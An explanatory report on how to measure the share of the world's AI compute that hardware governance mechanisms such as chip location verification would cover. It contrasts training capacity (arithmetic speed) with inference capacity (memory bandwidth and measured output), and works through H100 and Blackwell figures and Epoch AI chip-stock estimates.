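# Measuring how much AI compute hardware governance covers: training capacity versus inference capacity

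## What a coverage share measures, and why training and inference need different things from a chip

Hardware governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful of these chips. Some researchers want to go further and give the chips features that let an outside party check where they are or what they are doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach is appealing because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and share them around the world. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

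A hardware governance mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that lets someone verify, report or limit where the chip is or what it does. O'Gara and colleagues define the term broadly to include network cards and switches, and note that some mechanisms may need only new firmware on existing chips.

Location verification is one example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a chip exchanges messages with servers in several parts of the world. The delay of each reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip proves its identity with a private key, so a thief who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

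Another mechanism is usage reporting, in which the chip counts its own operations and an auditor compares the count with what the owner declared. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari lists tamper-resistant metering among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the new chips to spread.

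With a rollout that slow, any mechanism will for years sit on some chips and not on others. The obvious thing to ask is how much of the world's AI compute it reaches ("compute" is the field's word for computing capacity, or for the work done with it). A coverage share gives the answer as a fraction:

coverage share = compute carrying the mechanism ÷ all compute counted as relevant

### The same chips, four different shares

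Most of the trouble is in the denominator. Whoever calculates the share has to pick a unit, and also has to decide which chips count at all. Take an invented world with two kinds of chip:

| | Number of chips | Arithmetic speed, each | Memory bandwidth, each | Carries the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 100 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Chip B | 100 | 2 | 4 | No |

The mechanism covers 50% of the chips in this world. It covers 83% of the arithmetic speed, because the A chips supply 1,000 of the 1,200 units. The A chips supply 300 of the 700 units of memory bandwidth, so it covers 43% of that, where memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. If the B chips lack the fast connections that a large training run requires, someone who worries only about large training runs can reasonably leave them out, and then coverage is 100%.

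All four numbers describe the same installed hardware. One adviser could tell a minister that coverage is 43% and another that it is 100%, and both would have calculated correctly.

Two denominators matter for AI. The training denominator is the total compute suited to large training runs, counted mainly in arithmetic speed. The inference denominator is the total compute suited to running trained models, counted in memory bandwidth, memory capacity or measured output. The units differ because training and inference place very different demands on a chip.

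### Training, prefill and decode

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a chip performs roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Engineers count these floating-point operations in FLOP and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI writes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits used to store each number doubles the speed. It also halves the space the weights occupy.

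Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, which gives a language model most of its general knowledge, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Because the text already exists, a chip can work on thousands of tokens at once.

Inference means running the finished model, and it has two stages. During prefill, the chip reads the user's input and processes all the tokens in parallel, since they are available from the start. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training for this reason. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to run through the whole model again for every token.

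Running through the whole conversation again for every token would be hugely wasteful. So the chip keeps a store of intermediate results, known as keys and values, for each token it has already handled. This stored context is the KV cache. It grows with the conversation, each conversation needs its own, and the chip must read it back at every decode step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size at 16-bit precision as

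cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for keys and values, the last for the two bytes in a 16-bit number, and the "key-value heads" are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, the formula gives 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. Model designers have reduced this memory by having heads share keys and values. GPT-3, an older model without this sharing, would need 19.3 GB at 4,000 tokens.

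### The roofline rule on an H100

A chip running a model is doing two things at the same time, fetching bytes from memory and calculating with them. The slower activity sets the pace. Which one is slower depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Engineers call the resulting limit the roofline:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

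NVIDIA lists the main data-centre version of the H100 with 80 GB of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and speeds of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. The chip reaches those speeds only on weights that contain zeros in a regular pattern, according to *All About Rooflines*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by current and former Google DeepMind engineers. Ordinary dense arithmetic runs at half the listed rate, so the figures to use are 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit.

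Dividing 1,979 trillion operations by 3.35 trillion bytes gives about 591. A task in 8-bit arithmetic has to perform that many operations on each byte it fetches, or some of the arithmetic units will sit idle.

A 70-billion-parameter model with 8 bits (one byte) per weight takes up 70 GB and just about fits on the chip. To decode an answer for one user, the chip must read all 70 GB for each token, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for each token, 140 billion operations, takes 0.07 milliseconds. The intensity is 2 operations per byte, so the roofline limit is 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or about a third of one percent of the chip's peak. The user gets 48 tokens per second, and would still get about that many if 99% of the chip's arithmetic speed were disabled.

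Even the 21 milliseconds is a lower bound. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a measurement study, computes the same kind of bound by dividing the combined size of the weights and KV cache by peak bandwidth, then compares it with the times of real decode steps. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 1.3 GB cache would raise the bound only slightly, to 21.3 milliseconds.

Operators do not normally give a whole chip to one user. They batch: the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of many conversations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one decode step as the larger of two quantities:

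- reading time = bytes per weight × number of weights ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ FLOP/s

Only the arithmetic time depends on the batch size. It equals the time needed to read the weights from memory when the batch size is (bytes per weight × FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth), which is 295 for the H100 at 8-bit precision. This batch size doesn't depend on the number of weights.

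| Users in the batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 21 ms | 48 |
| 30 | 21 ms | 2.1 ms | 21 ms | 1,400 |
| 295 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 21 ms | 14,100 |
| 590 | 21 ms | 42 ms | 42 ms | 14,100 |

Up to 295 simultaneous users, each extra user barely slows the others. Beyond that, each one makes everyone wait longer, and total output stays flat. Numerical precision barely changes this threshold, because halving the bits per number halves the bytes the chip must read and doubles its arithmetic speed. *How To Scale Your Model* gets 298 for the same chip in 16-bit arithmetic, using slightly rounder figures.

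### What the stored context does to batching

The table leaves out the KV cache, which matters a lot in practice. On an 80 GB chip, 70 GB of weights leaves about 10 GB free, enough for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens at 1.3 GB each. The chip therefore runs out of memory capacity long before it reaches a batch of 295. Weights and cache compete for space in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. *More Performance From Every Byte*, an article on Nvidia's blog, calls HBM the "most contested tier" of storage (Elmeleegy, 2026).

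Operators can get around this by spreading the model over several chips. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for the weights and roughly 430 of these conversations. But at every step the chips have to read the caches as well as the weights. Reading all 640 GB at the server's combined bandwidth takes 24 milliseconds, which limits each chip to about 2,200 tokens per second even if the chips lose no time communicating. That is about 16% of the 14,100 in the table.

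A bigger batch would not help much, since each new conversation has its own cache. Patel and Singh make the general point that the attention step of decode, the part that uses the cache, stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size. On the figures used here, once conversations pass roughly 720 tokens, each one added to the batch adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so no batch size will make arithmetic the limit.

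This may explain why papers seem to disagree about large batches. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, finds that decode shifts towards an arithmetic limit as batches grow, and that at a batch of 256 its proposed decode chips are slower than H100s. *SLIM* (2026), a study of serving performance, cites work in which cache reads become the main bottleneck at large batches. Both can be true, because the bottleneck depends on how long the conversations are and how compactly the model stores them. Since AI agents carry long histories from one step to the next, it seems safer to assume by default that memory limits decode.

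Bandwidth alone is not a complete measure of inference, because prefill usually depends more on arithmetic speed. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, reports that decode in the Chinese model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. A service that reads long documents and writes one-line answers may therefore spend most of its time on arithmetic. However, *SPAD* finds that prefill becomes more sensitive to bandwidth when the input is very short, around 64 tokens, or very long.

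### Why pretraining keeps the arithmetic units busy

Pretraining can use very large batches because nobody is waiting for the next token and there is plenty of text. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of 512 passages of 4,096 tokens each on 128 chips, which is about two million tokens in total and 16,000 per chip, more than 50 times the threshold of roughly 300. The chip uses each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens, so the time spent fetching the weight is tiny compared with the time spent computing. MatX, a company that designs AI chips, describes models that reach about 70% efficiency in training but only about 10% in inference, close to the 16% in the eight-chip example.

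So a planner can estimate the length of a training run without knowing anything about memory bandwidth:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a training run averages over its whole length, including time lost to waiting and interruptions. If utilisation is 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% it takes 39 days, and at 50% it takes 23. If the developer can use 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the time halves.

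These quantities are realistic. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers, who build the most capable general-purpose models, typically train on large numbers of advanced chips, for instance more than 100,000 H100s. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months.

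The formula assumes that 100,000 chips can behave like a single machine, which is hard to achieve. Each chip works on its own slice of the text or the model. At every step the chips have to exchange and combine their results, or they would train many different models instead of one. The roofline rule applies to this traffic too, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA gives 900 GB per second for the H100's fastest links to its neighbours, about a quarter of the rate at which the chip reads its own memory. A chip therefore has to perform more than 1,000 operations for each byte it sends, or it will spend time waiting for the others. O'Gara and colleagues describe high-bandwidth communication between chips as a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems.

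Inference depends less than training on the connections between chips. Servers answering different users don't need to exchange data. But the largest models no longer fit on a few chips, and Ma and Patterson note that the chips sharing such a model exchange frequent small messages during decode, so low latency matters more for them than high bandwidth.

### From the chips to the two denominators

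A training denominator should therefore add up arithmetic speed, but only for chips with links good enough to join a large training run. The 2023 US executive order applied a similar test. Ansari recounts that it covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and more than 100 gigabits per second of networking. The speed threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

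Inference capacity has no equivalent single unit. Memory bandwidth is the easiest to add up. Epoch AI does this by multiplying the number of each type of chip shipped by that chip's bandwidth. The total tracks decode fairly well but does not capture prefill. Memory capacity determines which models fit and how many conversations a chip can hold, but not how fast anything runs. Elmeleegy reports that between two recent generations of Nvidia hardware, memory per chip rose by about 3% while the output of AI agents per dollar rose by up to 30 times on one benchmark. Tracking capacity alone would have missed nearly all of that change, although the benchmark figure is a vendor's best case and measures output per dollar rather than per chip.

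Measured output, in tokens per second, gets closest to what people care about, but it also depends on the model, the length of the conversations and the serving software. The drop from 14,100 to 2,200 tokens per second on the same H100 shows this. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s.

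The choice matters because these quantities grow at different rates. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. More recently, arithmetic capacity has grown more slowly than a measure of output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

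### Two purposes for a share

One reason to calculate a coverage share is to find out whether somebody could carry out a frontier training run entirely on chips without the mechanism. This requires the training denominator and the absolute number of uncovered chips, which a percentage doesn't show. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours. If a mechanism covers 95% of a stock of two million H100s, the remaining 100,000 chips can finish the run in a month. A stock of that size is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

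Scher and Thiergart state their test for a treaty in this absolute form. A data centre accounts for what its chips have been doing, then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. They would also exclude sites that cannot support a large run, which shrinks the denominator and makes the inspectors' job easier. But this could exclude too much, because developers are getting better at training across many separate sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run in secret. Twenty such groups would have the 100,000 chips of the example, though slow links between the sites would probably reduce utilisation to well below 40%.

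The other reason is to find out how much AI work could run unmonitored. Someone with a copy of a trained model doesn't need to train one, and chips unsuitable for a training cluster may still run that model well. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference across all copies of a deployed model critical to many policy goals, such as requiring developers to deploy a model only in line with an approved safety case (a structured argument that its use is safe). Inference is also a major use of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about as much compute for inference as for research and development.

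For this purpose, inference capacity is the right denominator. The percentage is also more informative than it is for training, because inference has no minimum like the 70 million chip-hours needed to finish training a model. At 2,200 tokens per second each, 100,000 uncovered H100s could produce 220 million tokens per second, and 10,000 could produce 22 million, starting on the first day. Those 10,000 chips would need most of a year to complete the training run.

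## The world's AI chips counted three ways: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and measured inference

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so any figure for the share that governance covers rests on an estimate of the total. Epoch AI bases its estimate on sales and states it in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak dense 8-bit arithmetic speed divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for inference and the major labs also use it for training. Another bit length would usually give similar ratios.

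This count is close to a training denominator, except that it includes chips whose links are too slow for a large training run.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from the company's quarterly AI computing revenue. It splits that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides by an estimated price. The revenue came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. If Hopper chips (the H100 and its higher-memory successor, the H200) brought in 80% of it at about $28,000 each, Nvidia sold 2.9 million of them that year. But Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, and that range alone means the figure could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.3 million.

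Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that provide one good check on the revenue model. Through October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is about 15% too low for Blackwell.

Epoch AI has less evidence on other chipmakers. For Google, it estimates how much the company pays Broadcom, which arranges the production of TPUs. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on one company disclosure and what it knows about a few large data centres, and for Huawei it relies on outside analysts. The count also covers AMD and, more recently, the Chinese maker Cambricon. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in Amazon's, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is about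 twice the bottom. It counts chips when they are delivered, so the total includes some not yet installed in a data centre. It does not subtract retired chips, but this probably makes little difference because the stock is growing so fast.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). These chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

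Later figures imply a higher total for the end of 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips come in two main versions, sold mostly in racks of 72 called GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips then, and estimates that together they provide roughly 40% of the world's arithmetic speed. At about 2.5 H100e each, these chips amount to 8.5 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 21 million.

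According to Epoch AI, the stock has grown by an average of 3.3-fold per year since 2022, although the most recent annual figure is the 2.6-fold mentioned earlier. If it grew at that lower rate through 2026, it passed 40 million H100e around September. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull between chip generations. Shipments from individual makers can still jump. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100e, with only 65% more chips.

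### Seventy million terabytes per second

The same sales data can give a total for memory bandwidth. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together move 70 million terabytes per second, a total growing 4.1-fold per year.

Nvidia's Hopper generation was again the hard part. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. This doesn't affect a count of arithmetic speed, because the two chips calculate equally fast, but it complicates a count of memory bandwidth, because the H200 has faster memory, and 76% more of it. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate each chip's share of shipments over time, using six pieces of public evidence such as analysts' reports and an export rule that implied about 2 million H200s in total. It estimated that H200s made up about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% by the first quarter of 2025.

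The published error range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second seems too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. It reflects only the choice of which version of each chip to assume where several exist, and the shipment figures used in the count have much wider intervals. The count also omits smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose inference chips use a different kind of memory.

Dividing 70 million terabytes per second by 21 million H100e gives 3.3 terabytes per second for each H100e, or 3.5 if the total was nearer 20 million. An actual H100 has 3.35. The world's stock therefore has, on average, almost exactly the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed as a single H100, and a mechanism spread evenly across all chips would cover the same share by either count.

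Mechanisms don't arrive evenly, though. They arrive with new chip models, and the balance differs from one model to the next:

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | TB/s per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 6.4 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 1 | 3.35 |
| H200 (2024) | 1 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Blackwell in 72-chip racks (from late 2024) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

An A100 has almost twice as much weight in the bandwidth count as in the arithmetic count. A million of them would make up 1.5% of the world's arithmetic speed and 2.9% of its memory bandwidth. An H200 has about 40% more weight in the bandwidth count, while Blackwell chips and the H100 have nearly the same weight in both.

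A country's share of the world's compute can also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, by arithmetic speed, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If a country had received no chips newer than the A100, its share of the world's memory bandwidth would be nearly double its share of arithmetic speed. China's case is more complicated because Nvidia designed chips for it with a different ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth.

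The published growth rates don't fit this picture very well. Total bandwidth grew 4.1-fold per year and total arithmetic speed 3.3-fold, but bandwidth should have grown more slowly when H100s replaced A100s, because H100s have half as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed. The switch to H200s raised bandwidth relative to arithmetic speed, which explains some of the discrepancy, and the two trends may also cover different periods. The gap between the rates is therefore weak evidence about which chips a bandwidth count favours, and the chip specifications are a better guide.

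### How many tokens the chips could produce

Bandwidth is a proxy for output. Epoch AI estimated the output itself in its article on a compute crunch. The estimate assumes that all 3.4 million Blackwell chips run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, for users who each expect at least 35 tokens per second.

The calculation applies the roofline rule to a whole rack. Take a rack of 72 GB200 chips and requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading the weights once for each output token takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack. Each user then adds 0.5 milliseconds of memory reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, most of it in prefill. Operators can overlap the two by doing one user's prefill while the memory is busy with another's decode. So with B users, a full cycle takes

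time in milliseconds = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B)

The two are equal at 869 users, the batch size beyond which extra users no longer add to the rack's output.

If a small model also predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, the rack could in theory produce a little over 600,000 tokens per second. The group then compared its performance model with 111 benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, real systems reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak bandwidth, with 5 milliseconds of overhead per token. This reduced the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second. The 30% figure partly reflects time that chips spend exchanging data with each other, which the performance model didn't treat separately. This shortfall wouldn't affect a coverage share if it were the same for every chip, but chips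 with slower links probably lose more.

For all Blackwell chips together, the estimates are:

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The chips are the same in each row, and output falls 40-fold as the requests get longer.

In this model, longer inputs make arithmetic the bottleneck at a smaller number of users, even though they also need larger caches in memory. Arithmetic becomes the limit at 869 users with 8,000 input tokens, but at 130 users with 25,000. This is because, in the model, the chips process every request from scratch, and reading a long input (prefill) takes a great deal of arithmetic. AI agents, however, mostly send the same long history again with a little added. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the chips can skip nearly all of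 the prefill, and memory is the limit.

Operators don't always keep the cache of context they have already processed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran recorded coding sessions on a server with eight Blackwell chips. When the server could use only its HBM, 60% of its prefill work went on context it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold. Operators can therefore add inference capacity without buying AI chips, and the increase won't appear in chip sales data.

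Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about 10-fold per year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. These are rough numbers based on proxies such as Google's reported token counts. If demand is outrunning supply, owners will keep old chips running for longer, which affects coverage because those chips lack any new governance mechanism.

### The Inference Performance Index

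Li's index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, rates each chip by how much inference it can do. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index holds the workload fixed and weighs three quantities that trade off against each other: how many requests a chip serves at once, how fast each user gets tokens, and how many tokens the chip produces in total. The index's unit is one GB300 chip.

On the agentic workloads in the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack is worth about 25 H100s, compared with 2.5 by 8-bit arithmetic speed. Its index score is about 1.9 times that of the same silicon in a group of eight, which is therefore worth about 13 H100s per chip.

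No single specification is anywhere near 25 times better. The GB300 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. How such modest gains could multiply is easier to see in a rough calculation. It is far simpler than the index, and uses the Kimi model again. The weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB of cache, scaling up from the 280 MB that Epoch AI gives for 8,000 tokens. Suppose the operator has kept every cache, so there is no prefill, and suppose the chips lose no time communicating. The table shows how many tokens per second each chip can then produce, depending on how fast the operator has promised to serve each user:

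| System | Memory | Bandwidth | 40 tokens/s per user | 50 tokens/s per user | 60 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 155 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | 1,230 | 1,090 | 950 |
| 72 GB300s | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 1,720 | 1,710 | 1,690 |

In the H100 server, the weights fill 500 of the 640 GB of memory, which leaves room for 31 conversations. Reading the weights takes 19 milliseconds of every step. In the large rack, it takes less than one millisecond because 72 chips split the reading, and nearly all the remaining bandwidth is used to read users' caches.

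A GB300 does the work of 11 H100s at 40 tokens per second and of 34 at 50 tokens per second. At 60, the H100 server can't serve anyone, because it would need to finish each step in under 17 milliseconds and reading the weights alone takes 19. The index's ratio of 25 falls between 11 and 34, which makes it believable, but the ratio is clearly very sensitive to the promised speed. An operator could still use H100s at 60 tokens per second by linking several servers or by having a small model guess upcoming tokens.

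The advantage also depends on the size of the model. If the weights are small compared with the caches, it shrinks towards the ratio of memory bandwidths, 2.4. Someone running a modest open model on old chips is therefore much better off than the index suggests, and a regulator worried about that person should not use the index.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with the sales data to get the growth rates given earlier, 4.6-fold for agentic capacity and 2.6-fold for arithmetic. Suppose that every chip sold during that year had carried a mechanism and no earlier chip did. The mechanism would cover the share of capacity added that year, which is 1 − 1/2.6, or 62%, of the world's arithmetic speed and 1 − 1/4.6, or 78%, of its capacity to run agents. This assumes that the growth came entirely from new chips and that nobody retired old ones.

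### Benchmarks on real hardware

The index is a model, so it helps to compare it with measurements. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX, which tests many combinations of chips and serving software. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes one test that uses requests of fixed length and another, AgentX, that replays real coding sessions in which the context grows from turn to turn. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports that AgentX began with 393 sessions and that the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

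Such sessions test much more than the chip. SemiAnalysis points out that the serving system has to send each conversation to the machines that hold its cache, move caches between machines, and move some of them to ordinary memory or disk when the HBM is full. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* therefore measures how many agents a system can serve at once, how long each waits for its first token, and how much output each chip delivers.

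On AgentX, SemiAnalysis measured 14,234 tokens per second per chip for the GB200 and 16,586 for the GB300, which is 17% more. Both ran GLM 5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model, at 135 tokens per second for each user. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has about 55% more memory, so the extra memory increases throughput, though less than proportionally.

The comparison with older chips matters most for coverage, but the measurements are less complete. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) include the H100 alongside Blackwell and AMD chips in *InferenceX v2*, but SemiAnalysis lists no H200 result for GLM 5.3 on AgentX. NVIDIA says that on AgentX the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and up to 80 times as much with a 2.8-trillion-parameter one. These are a vendor's best cases, but they show the effect of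 model size that the rough calculation predicts. Since a GB300 draws more power than an H200, the gaps per chip would be larger still. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 was about 20 times faster than Hopper chips on a separate benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Several measurements therefore support the index's finding that the gap in agentic work is far larger than 2.5, but they don't show that it is 25. Figures of 15, 20 and 80 for different models and units are about what one would expect if the gap depends heavily on the job.

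The choice of speed per user matters as much for measured results as for modelled ones. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. A system built on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, produced 48,929 tokens per second when it served 1,536 requests at once, and each user got about 32. With five requests it produced 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161. Total output differed 61-fold on the same kind of hardware.

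### A mechanism in every Blackwell chip

Now suppose that a mechanism, say location verification, sits in every Blackwell data-centre chip and in nothing else. How much of the world's AI compute did it cover at the end of 2025? The calculation needs these assumptions:

- There were 3.4 million Blackwell chips, 1.9 million of the GB200 type and 1.5 million of the GB300 type, all in 72-chip racks.
- Each had 2.5 H100e of arithmetic speed, and together they made up 40% of a world total of about 21 million H100e.
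- Each had 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, out of a world total of 70 million.
- For agentic work, a GB300 counts as 1, an H100 as 1/25, and a GB200 as 0.86. The last number is the ratio on AgentX, borrowed because it is a direct measurement of both chips.
- Nvidia made 60% of the world's arithmetic speed, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's "over 60%". Older Nvidia chips therefore had 20% of the total and other makers' chips 40%.

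The mechanism covers 8.5 million of 21 million H100e (40%) by arithmetic speed, and 27 million of 70 million terabytes per second (39%) by memory bandwidth.

For agentic work, the Blackwell chips add up to 3.1 million GB300-equivalents. The older Nvidia chips, counted at 1/25 of a GB300-equivalent per H100e, add less than 0.2 million. The contribution from other makers, mainly Google and Amazon, is uncertain. Their chips add about 0.3 million if they perform as poorly as the H100 per unit of arithmetic speed, which makes coverage 86%, or 3.4 million if they perform as well as the GB300, which makes it 47%.

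| Count | Blackwell | World | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 8.5 million H100e | 21 million | 40% |
| Memory bandwidth | 27 million TB/s | 70 million | 39% |
| Agentic work, other makers' chips like the H100 | 3.1 million GB300-equivalents | 3.6 million | 86% |
| Agentic work, other makers' chips like the GB300 | 3.1 million GB300-equivalents | 6.7 million | 47% |

The truth probably lies between the last two rows. Google links its TPUs in large groups, which should help them with big models. Faisal reports preview results on AgentX in which Amazon's newest chip delivers up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but that chip was too new to make up much of the 2025 stock.

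Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed lowers the coverage of a new mechanism by only one percentage point. It doubles the A100's weight, but too few A100s are left in the total for this to matter, and the H100 has nearly the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed as Blackwell. The index changes the count much more, because Nvidia's older chips hold 20% of the world's arithmetic speed but only 2% to 5% of its agentic capacity. A policymaker who switched from arithmetic speed to bandwidth to account for inference would therefore see almost no change in coverage, whereas switching to the index might double it.

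If the count of Blackwell chips is 15% too low, as it was when checked against Huang's figures, the first two shares rise to about 44% and 43%. Rating the GB200 at 0.6 instead of 0.86 lowers the 86% only to 84%. If chips with poor links had a tenth of the world's arithmetic speed, excluding them from the training denominator would raise the 40% to 44%. These changes are all much smaller than the uncertainty about Google's and Amazon's chips, which is almost 40 percentage points.

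Coverage of inference also depends on the type of work. The index assumes agentic use of large models. If operators had to process every long input from scratch, arithmetic speed would limit inference, and coverage would fall back towards 40%.

New chips can also undo high coverage quickly. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 on one AgentX setting. If the typical advantage per chip is only 10-fold, about 310,000 Rubin chips without the mechanism would match the agentic capacity of all 3.4 million Blackwells, but they would add little to a count of chips.

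The chips without the mechanism have a large capacity by any of these measures. Their combined arithmetic speed is nearly 13 million H100e, enough for more than a hundred clusters that could each finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month. Blackwell chips are estimated to produce 500 million tokens per second with 128,000-token inputs. If the chips without the mechanism have 14% of the world's inference capacity, as in the 86% case, they can produce about 80 million tokens per second, enough to serve about 2 million long conversations at once at 35 tokens per second each. If arithmetic speed is a better guide to their inference capacity, they can serve about 20 million.

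## Nvidia's H20: a weak training chip and a strong inference chip

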